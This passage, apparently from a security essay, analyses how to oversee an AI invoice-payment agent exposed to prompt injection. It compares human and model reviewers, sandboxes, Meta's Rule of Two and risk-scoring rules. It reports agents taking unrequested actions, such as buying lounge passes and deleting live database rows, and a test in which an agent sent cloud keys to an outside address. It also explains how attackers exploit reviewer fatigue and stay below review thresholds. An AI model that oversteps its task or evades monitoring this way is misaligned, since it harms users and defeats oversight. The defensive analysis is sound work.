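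| Isolation from the network | Leaks to outsiders and malicious downloads | Live web pages and outside services | No |
| A fresh session | Further influence from text already in the agent's context | Work in progress | No, but the text must not come back |
| A full stop | All further actions by the agent | All of its work | No |

The last column applies once the company has tightened the limits. Somebody still has to decide when to tighten them, but once the agent has no payment tool, it can't pay a thief, however convincing his email is.

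If the thief's email is still in the inbox, the agent will read it again in a fresh session, so the company has to quarantine the email and check the agent's saved notes before restarting. Restarting also deletes any limits the user set only in conversation.

Review by another model works best if the reviewer and the agent make different mistakes. Ghanem examines this problem for models that write and test software in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), and the same mathematics applies here. For a given attack, let b be the chance that the agent obeys it, and t the chance that the reviewer then misses the resulting action. The share of attacks that get past both is

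E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all attacks. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the attacks that fool the agent also tend to fool the reviewer. Suppose the agent obeys 5 per cent of attacks and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad actions in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed. If the reviewer misses half of the attacks that fool the agent, 2.5 per cent succeed. Ghanem recommends measuring this overlap for each pair of models, since two vendors' models may have learned from much the same data. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool results, so an attacker's text can't persuade it directly, which probably reduces the overlap.

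### The planted command

Anthropic compared review by people with review by a model before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

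The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

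With so many testers, chance can't explain the difference, but the study's design may exaggerate it. The codebase was artificial, so the testers had no data of their own to lose. A clerk who will have to explain a missing €50,000 may read more carefully than they did. Each tester also received only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people at different points. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

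The study also comes from Anthropic, which makes auto mode. Its 89 per cent figure applies to clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode did far worse on Ji and colleagues' deliberately unclear requests. Willison points out that even on Anthropic's figures, 11 per cent of the dangerous commands get through. Still, these flaws would have to be very large to reverse the result.

An independent study found that people were more careful but still unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

 

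When people had to approve every action, they blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. There were only 18 descriptions, written in plain language, which may be why people did much better than Anthropic's testers.

Fatigue doesn't explain all of the bad approvals. In a second group, a model cleared eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but blocked no more of the unrequested actions (53.9 per cent). In the group that was asked about every action, 88 per cent of people allowed a call to the airport that the user hadn't requested, presumably because it seemed helpful.

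A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 133 of 199, and overall they blocked only about 40 per cent of unrequested actions. The study can't show why they approved so many, but Yan concludes that "ask is not a neutral compromise", since it only postpones the decision. If a high threat level changed the invoice agent's rules from "allow" to "ask", it would also only postpone decisions.

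### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. But they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

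Users also turn off prompts that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for users to judge the action (some reports involved both). A company that responds to a threat by adding hundreds of prompts may therefore end up with fewer checks than before.

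Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

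Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Comparing them could also mislead. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, 24 sessions in each contained severe harm, and the system flagged all of these. If it also flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode but only 357 in manual mode, severe harm would appear in 2.4 per cent of flagged auto sessions and 6.3 per cent of flagged manual ones, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their own mode. Those who work on live systems may prefer manual approval because their work is risky, which would put more severe harm in the manual group regardless of who reviewed the agent's actions.

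The flagged sessions are therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, and the tester study is stronger evidence. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When extra prompts reduce protection

Let a be the share of attacks that already reach a person under the normal rules, and d the share of those that the person catches. If a high threat level sends every action to that person, who now catches a share d′, the change helps only if

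d′ > a × d

Suppose asking a person to approve every action lowers the share of attacks they catch, among those they review, from 17 to 10 per cent. The extra prompts then help only if fewer than 59 per cent of attacks reached the person before. If the invoice agent already asked about new accounts and large payments, and nine in ten attacks involved one or the other, asking about everything would reduce the share of all attacks caught from 15 to 10 per cent.

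*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges a fixed number of requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests had to judge all 125 actions in the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42 per cent under the best setting, which sent the reviewer 64 per cent of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue, so the simulation is not evidence that it occurs. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh.

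The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time under a strict policy that sends 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer. Under a policy that sends 26 per cent, it never succeeds until there are about 100 harmless actions. An attacker could also overload the reviewer in the same way by setting off false alarms.

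### Taking abilities away

Removing an ability works no matter how tired the clerk is, and even when the user has been deceived. InfoQ (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a provenance label would have marked it as trusted, and a reviewer that only compared the action with the request would have approved the action.

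A sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, can stop such a theft. Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that keys which never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain access to the network.

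Isolation has gaps too. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outbound connection can still leak whatever it can read, and that one with write access to a project can still damage the code. The news site Forkast reports that a company's security monitoring software often can't observe what happens inside the sandbox.

The company also has to remove the right ability. Letting the invoice agent connect only to the bank's address would protect the supplier list but not the money, because a fraudulent payment goes through the bank. Blocking the agent from paying new accounts would stop that payment, and the agent could still draft invoices and pay known suppliers. Lockdown Mode, by contrast, blocks leaks but not false answers.

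### Fewer and better-informed decisions

People make better decisions when a request contains the facts they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

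In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests when the screen gave a short description of the action, 43.3 per cent when it also gave the action's exact details, and 32.5 per cent when it added the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth screen had the same facts as the third but summarised what the action would do and linked to the evidence, and people using it approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests.

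The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the fourth screen and 16.3 seconds with the first, so in half an hour a clerk could decide about 54 well-explained requests or 110 short ones. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests with the fourth screen, 85.8 per cent compared with 91.7 per cent. Only 20 people used each screen, so it is uncertain whether the summary works better than the plain log, and most of the gain may come from supplying the facts. When unsafe requests are rare, as they are in most offices, people may stop reading even a good screen.

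Most existing prompts fall well short of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical prompt is a single-line raw command. It also describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

The invoice agent could present one list of payments each morning instead of 50 separate requests. The list would show routine payments as a total and any payment to a changed account separately, with the source of the new account number and the deadline for recalling the money. One decision would then cover many actions, as endorsing an email once does. The software would have to restrict the agent to exactly the payments approved, because otherwise an injection that arrived after the approval could add another.

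Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a company shouldn't use it alone. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions by itself, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs of one small agent. The number of harmless runs the agent completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest letting the software handle clear cases and having people review cases where evidence is missing.

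### When a person is too slow

Some hostile situations seem to call for more autonomy. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* reports figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025, criminals who broke into one computer took an average of 29 minutes to move to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest because it sells automated defences, but attackers' use of AI also suggests a need for more autonomy. *BlueSTAR* (2026) cites a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which AI agents took thousands of actions at machine speed.

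Ghanem accepts that a person can't approve every defensive action in time, and proposes that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance. The defending agent may then take these actions immediately, within set bounds. A supervisor can stop the agent and later checks a sample of its actions. Actions in the approved class must be reversible within a time that the organisation can tolerate. The table gives examples.

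| Action | May the agent act first? | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank and merge alerts | Yes | The agent changes nothing else |
| Block an address or slow a connection | Yes | The restriction expires automatically |
| Disconnect a live machine | Sometimes | Someone has tested automatic restoration |
| Install a patch written by a model | Sometimes | Fixed tests pass and the system can undo the patch automatically |
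| Attack the company's own live systems as a test | No | A person authorises each target |
| Change the list of permitted actions | No | The accountable person decides |

Reversibility matters because most alarms may be false. Let q be the probability that an alarm is genuine, λ the loss per minute during an attack, t the minutes a person needs to respond, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting first is worthwhile if qλt is greater than (1 − q)F, or

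q > F/(F + λt)

Suppose an attack costs €1,000 a minute and a person needs 30 minutes to respond. If wrongly blocking an address costs €500, the agent should act without waiting whenever the alarm has more than a 1.6 per cent chance of being genuine. If wrongly wiping a server costs €300,000, the chance must exceed 91 per cent before the agent does that alone. At Binance, where the theft averaged $26 million a minute, waiting five minutes for someone to approve a freeze would have cost about $130 million.

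Practice mostly follows this division. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) finds that 85.7 per cent of defensive systems can take some actions on their own, but generally only lower-risk ones such as sorting alerts and applying predefined fixes. *BlueSTAR* reports that analysts still decide which alerts are real and which remedy is best, and argues that this made sense when attacks moved at human speed. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) would authorise autonomous defence only if people can interrupt it, recover from it and reconstruct what it did.

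The speed argument therefore supports letting a defending agent impose restrictions quickly, but not giving more freedom to the agent under attack. A fraud monitor could freeze the invoice agent's payments within seconds, but the invoice agent should not gain the right to pay a new account because someone emails to say the matter is urgent. The monitor needs limits too, since an attacker who learns what triggers it could get honest suppliers blocked. Making its restrictions expire automatically keeps that damage small.

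Some irreversible actions are too urgent to wait for approval, and under Ghanem's scheme the agent can't take them. The company may be able to avoid the problem by making the action reversible, for instance by having its bank hold outgoing transfers for an hour.

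## Combining signals about the agent and its surroundings

Holding a transfer for an hour or having a clerk read it first costs a company a little each time. Most transfers are harmless, so the company needs a rule for deciding which ones to check. The rule has to combine what the company knows about the agent with what it knows about the agent's surroundings.

### An expected-loss rule

Let q be the chance that someone is using a given email or record to attack the agent, s the chance that the agent complies with an attack, and m the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake of its own. Attacks cause a bad payment with probability qs, so when these numbers are small, the total chance of a bad payment is about qs + m. If a bad payment loses L, the expected loss without a review is about (qs + m)L.

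A reviewer who catches a share r of harmful actions prevents r(qs + m)L of that loss. If each review costs c, reviewing pays when

r(qs + m)L > c

The agent-level terms are s and m. The company can estimate s by having testers attack the agent, and m from the agent's track record in ordinary work. The context-level terms are q, which depends on the threat level and on who wrote the data, and L, the stakes. The reviewer determines r and c. The division isn't exact, because s also depends on the attacker's skill and m on how hard the task is.

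Suppose a wrong payment loses $10,000, m is 0.0001, and a review costs $0.50, roughly a minute of a clerk's time. Suppose also that r is 0.136, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Reviewing then pays when qs + m is greater than 0.50/(0.136 × 10,000), or about 0.00037. All the figures in the table except r are invented.

| Action | q | s | qs + m | Loss a review prevents | Does a $0.50 review pay? |
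| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 payment from the company's ledger | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0001005 | $0.14 | No |
| $10,000 payment from an unknown sender's email | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | $0.82 | Yes |
| The same email, read by a more resistant agent | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00011 | $0.15 | No |
| Reversible $10 action from an unknown sender's email | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | $0.0008 | No |

The same agent needs a review when it makes a payment based on the email, but not when it makes one based on the ledger. An agent more resistant to attacks could make both payments without review. The $10 action never needs a review, because a review would save only about 7 cents even if every email were an attack.

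A clean record in ordinary work doesn't remove the need to review the email payment. Even if the agent never made a mistake of its own, so that m was zero, a review would still prevent $0.68 of loss. To justify dropping the review, the company needs evidence that s is below about 0.027. By the rule of three, this requires about 112 independent attacks with no successes. No attack succeeded in auto mode's 720 runs, which would be enough evidence if the runs were independent, but not if they amount to only 72 independent trials. Showing that s is as low as 0.001 would require 3,000 such attacks.

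Estimates can be rough as long as they lead to the right decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of merging several probability forecasts into one, shows that a wrong forecast adds to losses only when it leads to a different action than the true probability would. The company could underestimate q for its ledger by a factor of 500 and still be right not to review. It would need a much more accurate estimate for the email, because reviewing would no longer be worthwhile if q were half as high.

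The rule also ignores reviewers' mistakes, such as a clerk mistyping the amount of a correct payment. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for these with h, the chance that an item is wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only when the chance of an error beforehand exceeds h + c/L. If h is 0.0002, reviewing the ledger payments would make errors more likely, even if review were free.

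The value of c also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that every extra minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so the level of risk that justifies a review should rise when the reviewer is busy. Using r also assumes that reviewers agree on what is harmful. When Turan had language models play different reviewers and label an agent's actions, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

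Errors can also cause further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per unreviewed action grow with the share a of actions that nobody reviews. If h is now the basic harm per action and β is how strongly errors spread, the cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

This is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, it is best to leave 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. When the harm exceeds the review cost, it is best to review every action. The formula assumes that reviews catch everything and treats all actions alike, so it is less useful than the expected-loss rule for judging a single payment. But it shows that L should include later damage. If the invoice agent saves a false note about a supplier, the loss includes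 every payment that relies on the note.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless items. If d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

When 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, 1.9 per cent of the detector's alarms are genuine, because 1,000 items produce about one genuine alarm and 50 false ones. With the same detector, the share rises to 68 per cent when 1 item in 10 is an attack.

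The base-rate fallacy, in this setting, means ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson applied the idea to security software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be genuine. Research on industrial plants led him to think that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false.

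*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It studies waiting-time policies as an alternative. Waiting could be dangerous with an AI agent, which may make a payment within seconds, but a company can instead vary how strongly it responds to an alarm.

Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is an attack, and the other figures are those of the less resistant agent. Before an alarm, reviewing a $10,000 payment prevents $0.20 of loss on average, less than the $0.50 the review costs. After an alarm, q rises to 0.019 and a review prevents $1.40, so the clerk should review the payment even though the alarm is probably false. Freezing the payment for a day would prevent all of the loss, about $10 on average, but if the delay costs $20, the freeze isn't worthwhile. It would be worthwhile where 1 email in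 10 is an attack, because it would then prevent $340 of loss on average.

This works only if the clerk stays alert. With 200 emails a day, the detector would raise ten false alarms a day and a genuine one about every five days. Reviewing after an alarm is no longer worthwhile when r falls below 4.8 per cent, and Anthropic's testers were down to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts.

### Weighted scores and highest ratings

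Some published frameworks replace these estimates with a risk score. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average. A language model rates an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context that applies. If x(c,d) is the rating for dimension d in context c, p(c|d) the weight of that context, and u(d) the weight of the dimension, the score out of 100 is

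γ = 100 × Σ u(d) [Σ p(c|d) x(c,d)] / Σ u(d)

With the sample thresholds, actions that score below 30 go ahead automatically, those from 30 to 60 need some safeguard, and those above 60 go to a person. In one example, submitting a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the email address with its user first.

AURA has no fixed term for the likelihood of an attack. In the example, the website's trustworthiness is part of the context, but the dimensions are consent, autonomy, reversibility, cascading impact and privacy. A company can add a dimension for hostility, though it may have little effect. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possible split, giving universal dimensions 50 per cent of the weight, industry-specific ones 40 per cent and action-specific ones 10 per cent. If the threat level were the only action-specific dimension, the most hostile setting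 would add 10 points to the score, and actions scoring up to 30 are approved automatically.

An average can also hide one serious danger among many small ones. If nine equally weighted dimensions score 0.1 and a tenth scores 1, the overall score is 19, low enough for automatic approval. AURA also measures how concentrated the risk is (54 out of 100 in this case) and recommends a targeted review when a low average hides a high rating. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so the company would have to add a rule for concentrated risk.

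AURA also stores past decisions, and if the user has consistently approved low-risk sign-ups, it lets them go ahead without asking. Since Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of prompts, a history of approvals may reflect the user's habits more than the risk.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, reject averaging because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They rate an agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent is high-risk if its highest rating is 3, medium-risk if it is 2, and low-risk if it is 1. Full autonomy, level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, also makes an agent high-risk.

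The average in this rule never changes the result. Ratings can't average 1.5 unless at least one of them is 2 or more, and if they are all 1, so is the average. Apart from adjustments for the level of autonomy, the formula is therefore

tier = max(x₁, …, x₁₂)

This formula prevents a good rating from cancelling a bad one, but it hardly distinguishes between agents. Liu and colleagues rate four of seven typical agents as high-risk and the other three as medium-risk, including even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer. They acknowledge that people may find ARC too restrictive, but argue that identifying a danger early helps developers build safeguards.

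The twelve dimensions cover matters such as autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and how far harm could spread, but none measures the likelihood of an attack. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 for action authority, so an invoice agent that pays suppliers by itself would be high-risk whether it was reading the ledger or a stranger's email. Liu and colleagues give their example commerce agent only 1 on that dimension and rate it medium-risk, which illustrates their warning that different users may score the same agent differently.

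Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for the agents in a bank's inventory:

R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T

Here I is the potential impact from 1 to 10, A is the degree of autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a count of the agent's tools, weighted by how much harm they can do and capped at 20. The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those below 15.2 are in the bottom tier.

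Suppose the invoice agent has an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 4. It can search the ledger (0.5), read outside email (1), write drafts (2.5) and make payments (5), so T is 9. It scores 22.8, in the middle tier, for every payment it makes. The definition of I covers harm from an output that an attacker caused, so the score reflects how much harm an attack could do but not how likely one is. Text from strangers affects the score only through the weight of the email tool, which adds 0.4 points.

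The expected-loss rule also lets a small s offset much of a large q, which is justified because an attack the agent ignores does no harm. But 3,000 clean payments lower only m in this rule. A weighted average that includes the agent's record would let those payments offset the danger in a stranger's email, although they contain almost no evidence about attacks.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines an overall trust score with minimum requirements. An agent gets an ability, such as a payment tool, only if its overall score is high enough and it meets a separate minimum on each layer of trust that the ability requires, so a high score on one layer can't make up for failing another.

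### The Rule of Two as a gate

A fixed gate blocks an action, or sends it for approval, whenever certain conditions hold, without using a score. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, requires supervision when an agent combines, within one session, untrustworthy input (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the power to change things or communicate with the outside (C).

Removing any one of the three stops the attack at a different point. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads spam containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real inbox to steal. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft. An agent can also switch between pairs during a session. For example, it can browse the web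 first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as leaks, while his own lethal trifecta covers only leaks. He objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter.

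That answer works if the company has correctly judged which systems matter. It might rate a public help page as unimportant, even though a prompt-injected agent could post a notice there telling customers to pay a different account.

The combination of B and C isn't safe either, because the agent can make mistakes of its own. An agent that pays from a clean ledger needs no supervision under the rule, but if m is 0.0001, its mistakes cost an average of $1 per $10,000 payment. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes.

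Unlike the expected-loss rule, the Rule of Two doesn't depend on how well an agent resists attacks. It requires supervision even for the more resistant agent in the table, where a $0.50 review prevents only $0.15 of loss. The argument for accepting this cost is that estimates of s have sometimes been badly wrong. Willison describes research from October 2025 on 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Models have become much more resistant since then, but if the resistant agent's true s were 0.9, the expected loss on each payment from a stranger's email would be $91, compared with the $1.10 the company had calculated.

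A clerk who catches 13.6 per cent of bad payments would prevent only about $12 of that $91, so supervision by a tired person is a weak safeguard. Meta also accepts "another reliable means of validation", which for the invoice agent could be a program that blocks payments to any account not in the ledger.

### When the inputs move together

The attack part of the expected-loss rule, q × s × L, has the same form as a formula that US agencies used to rank terrorism risks. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises that formula partly for ignoring correlations between its terms.

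Attackers cause such correlations by targeting large payments. Suppose 90 per cent of the payments that strangers request by email are for $1,000, with a q of 0.001, and the other 10 per cent are for $91,000, with a q of 0.091. The average payment is $10,000 and the average q is 0.01. Multiplying these averages by an s of 0.05 gives an expected loss from attacks of $5 per payment. Calculating the loss for each group separately, then weighting by the group's share of payments, gives about $41, because most of the attacks are on the large payments. The company should therefore apply the rule to each payment, or at least to narrow groups, instead of using averages for the whole mailbox.

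Correlation between detectors also affects how much a second alarm adds. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, an alarm from both raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 27 per cent. If the second detector only repeats what the first reports, the chance stays at 1.9 per cent, the same as after one alarm. Most pairs probably fall in between, because two detectors trained on the same public attacks will tend to learn the same suspicious phrases. A company can measure this overlap by checking how often both flag the same harmless email.

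The safest second signal comes from a different kind of source from the first. An email's wording may influence both a text detector and the agent's judgement, but it can't change whether the account number it gives is in the ledger.

### When attackers know the rule

With q at 0.01 and s at 0.05, reviewing a payment prompted by a stranger's email is worth the cost only if the payment exceeds about $6,100. An attacker who discovers this threshold can send invoices for $6,000 to avoid review. Attacks then make up a larger share of the payments below the threshold, so the q that the company used to set it is too low for those payments.

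*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a more extreme example. A defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. Any ranking the defender produces will therefore be wrong.

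Keeping the rule secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan by 900,000, or from each plan by 800,000. Defending only against B would be best if the attacker always chose B, the more promising plan. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the defences saves 576,000.

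A patient attacker waits until his chance of success is high, so s at the moment of an attack can be well above its average in tests. An attacker targeting the invoice agent might wait for the first day after a model update, or for a week when the usual clerk is away.

Brown and Cox recommend planning for a range of possible probabilities and choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. If the company thinks q for strangers' emails could be as high as 0.05, it would review payments above about $1,400 instead of $6,100. Attackers could still keep their payment requests below $1,400, but each successful attack would bring in less, and a daily cap would limit the total.

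### Raising and lowering a level

A company that constantly recalculates an agent's permissions can react quickly, but those permissions may switch on and off repeatedly. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, software recomputes every permission at every step, so an agent loses an ability as soon as its trust score falls too low and regains it as soon as the score recovers. If a payment tool required a score of 0.70, an agent whose score moved between 0.69 and 0.71 could gain and lose the tool many times during one task, and an attacker would need it to be available only once.

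Setting a higher threshold for regaining the tool than for losing it prevents this. The agent might lose the tool below 0.70 and regain it only above 0.80. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a related design in a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with examples from its validation tests. If the difference exceeds a set limit, a person examines some of the reasoning while the agent continues to work. If it exceeds one and a half times the limit, or the first warning stays unresolved for too long, the software quarantines the agent. The agent must then pass the full set of validation tests before it can return.

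The limits need careful calibration. In a simulation, Narayanan and Nagaraj first set the limit by comparing two large samples of normal reasoning. The monitor was supposed to flag 5 per cent of normal top-tier agents, but it flagged about 90 per cent because the live monitor compares a large sample with a much smaller one, which is noisier. Matching the sample sizes during calibration fixed the problem.

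Waiting for several events before raising a level also reduces false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of auto mode sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block, so a rule that reacted to a single block would interrupt all of those sessions. Auto mode falls back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Its false-positive rate is 0.4 per cent, so if false blocks were independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million cases and would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty false blocks. The real chance is higher, because an agent whose harmless action is blocked often tries something similar.

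Counts work less well against attacks spread over a long time. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) addresses this by carrying the estimated attack risk forward from one round of an agent's work to the next. The agent can also lose abilities in stages until it can only read, and a high enough total halts it. But a total that never falls will eventually stop any agent that gets false alarms. If the mailbox detector produces ten false alarms a day and the limit is 50, the invoice agent would stop every five working days even if nobody attacked it.

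The company can avoid both problems by treating single emails and the whole mailbox separately. One alarm affects only the email that caused it. The threat level for the whole mailbox rises only after 20 alarms in a day, and returns to normal after two days without new evidence. If ten alarms a day is normal, false alarms alone would raise the level about once a year.

### A layered design

These methods work better in layers than as one score. For the invoice agent, the layers could be:

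| Layer | What it does | What can loosen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed gates | Software refuses accounts that aren't in the ledger and enforces a daily cap; a clerk phones the supplier before adding an account | A decision by a named manager, outside the agent's session |
| Expected-loss rule | A payment goes to a reviewer when r(qs + m)L > c, using the highest plausible q for its source | New attack tests for s, and the agent's record for m |
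| Alarms about one item | Software holds the email and the payments that depend on it | A clerk's check through a separate channel |
| Mailbox threat level | Software raises q for all outside email after many alarms or a bank's warning | Two days without new evidence |

The gates come first because no estimate can override them and because they reduce the losses left for the other layers. An injection can no longer send money to a thief's account, only to a supplier already on file, who may return it. If suppliers return nine in ten wrong payments, L falls to a tenth of the amount paid. With q at 0.05, the clerk needs to see payments prompted by strangers' emails only above about $14,000, instead of $1,400.

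The second layer can use more than one reviewer. If a model reviewer costs one cent per payment and catches 89 per cent of bad payments, the share of planted commands that auto mode caught, it is worth running on ledger payments that could lose more than about $110. False invoices are harder to recognise than plainly dangerous commands, so the model may catch a smaller share, but even at 10 per cent it would be worth running above about $1,000. The clerk would review ledger payments only above about $36,600. If the clerk and the model tend to miss the same payments, these figures overstate what each adds.

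The last column leaves out an agent's own report that an email looks genuine, because an agent's reports should be used only to tighten limits. After a model update, s and m return to cautious values until the company has new evidence.

The design costs money and causes delays. An honest supplier who changes banks has to wait for a phone call, even if the agent has never fallen for an attack. Planning for a q of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.01 also leads to unnecessary reviews. For a payment that could lose $1,500, a review would cost $0.50 and prevent only $0.12 of loss. Forty such reviews a day would waste about $15. A company might reasonably pay that to insure against a wrong estimate of q, but one with thousands of small payments a day might not.

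It also takes work to maintain. Someone has to estimate q for each source, commission new attack tests and correct the ledger, since a fraudulent account entered in it by mistake would pass the gate. The layers check only payments, so a boastful offer could still sway which supplier the agent recommends.
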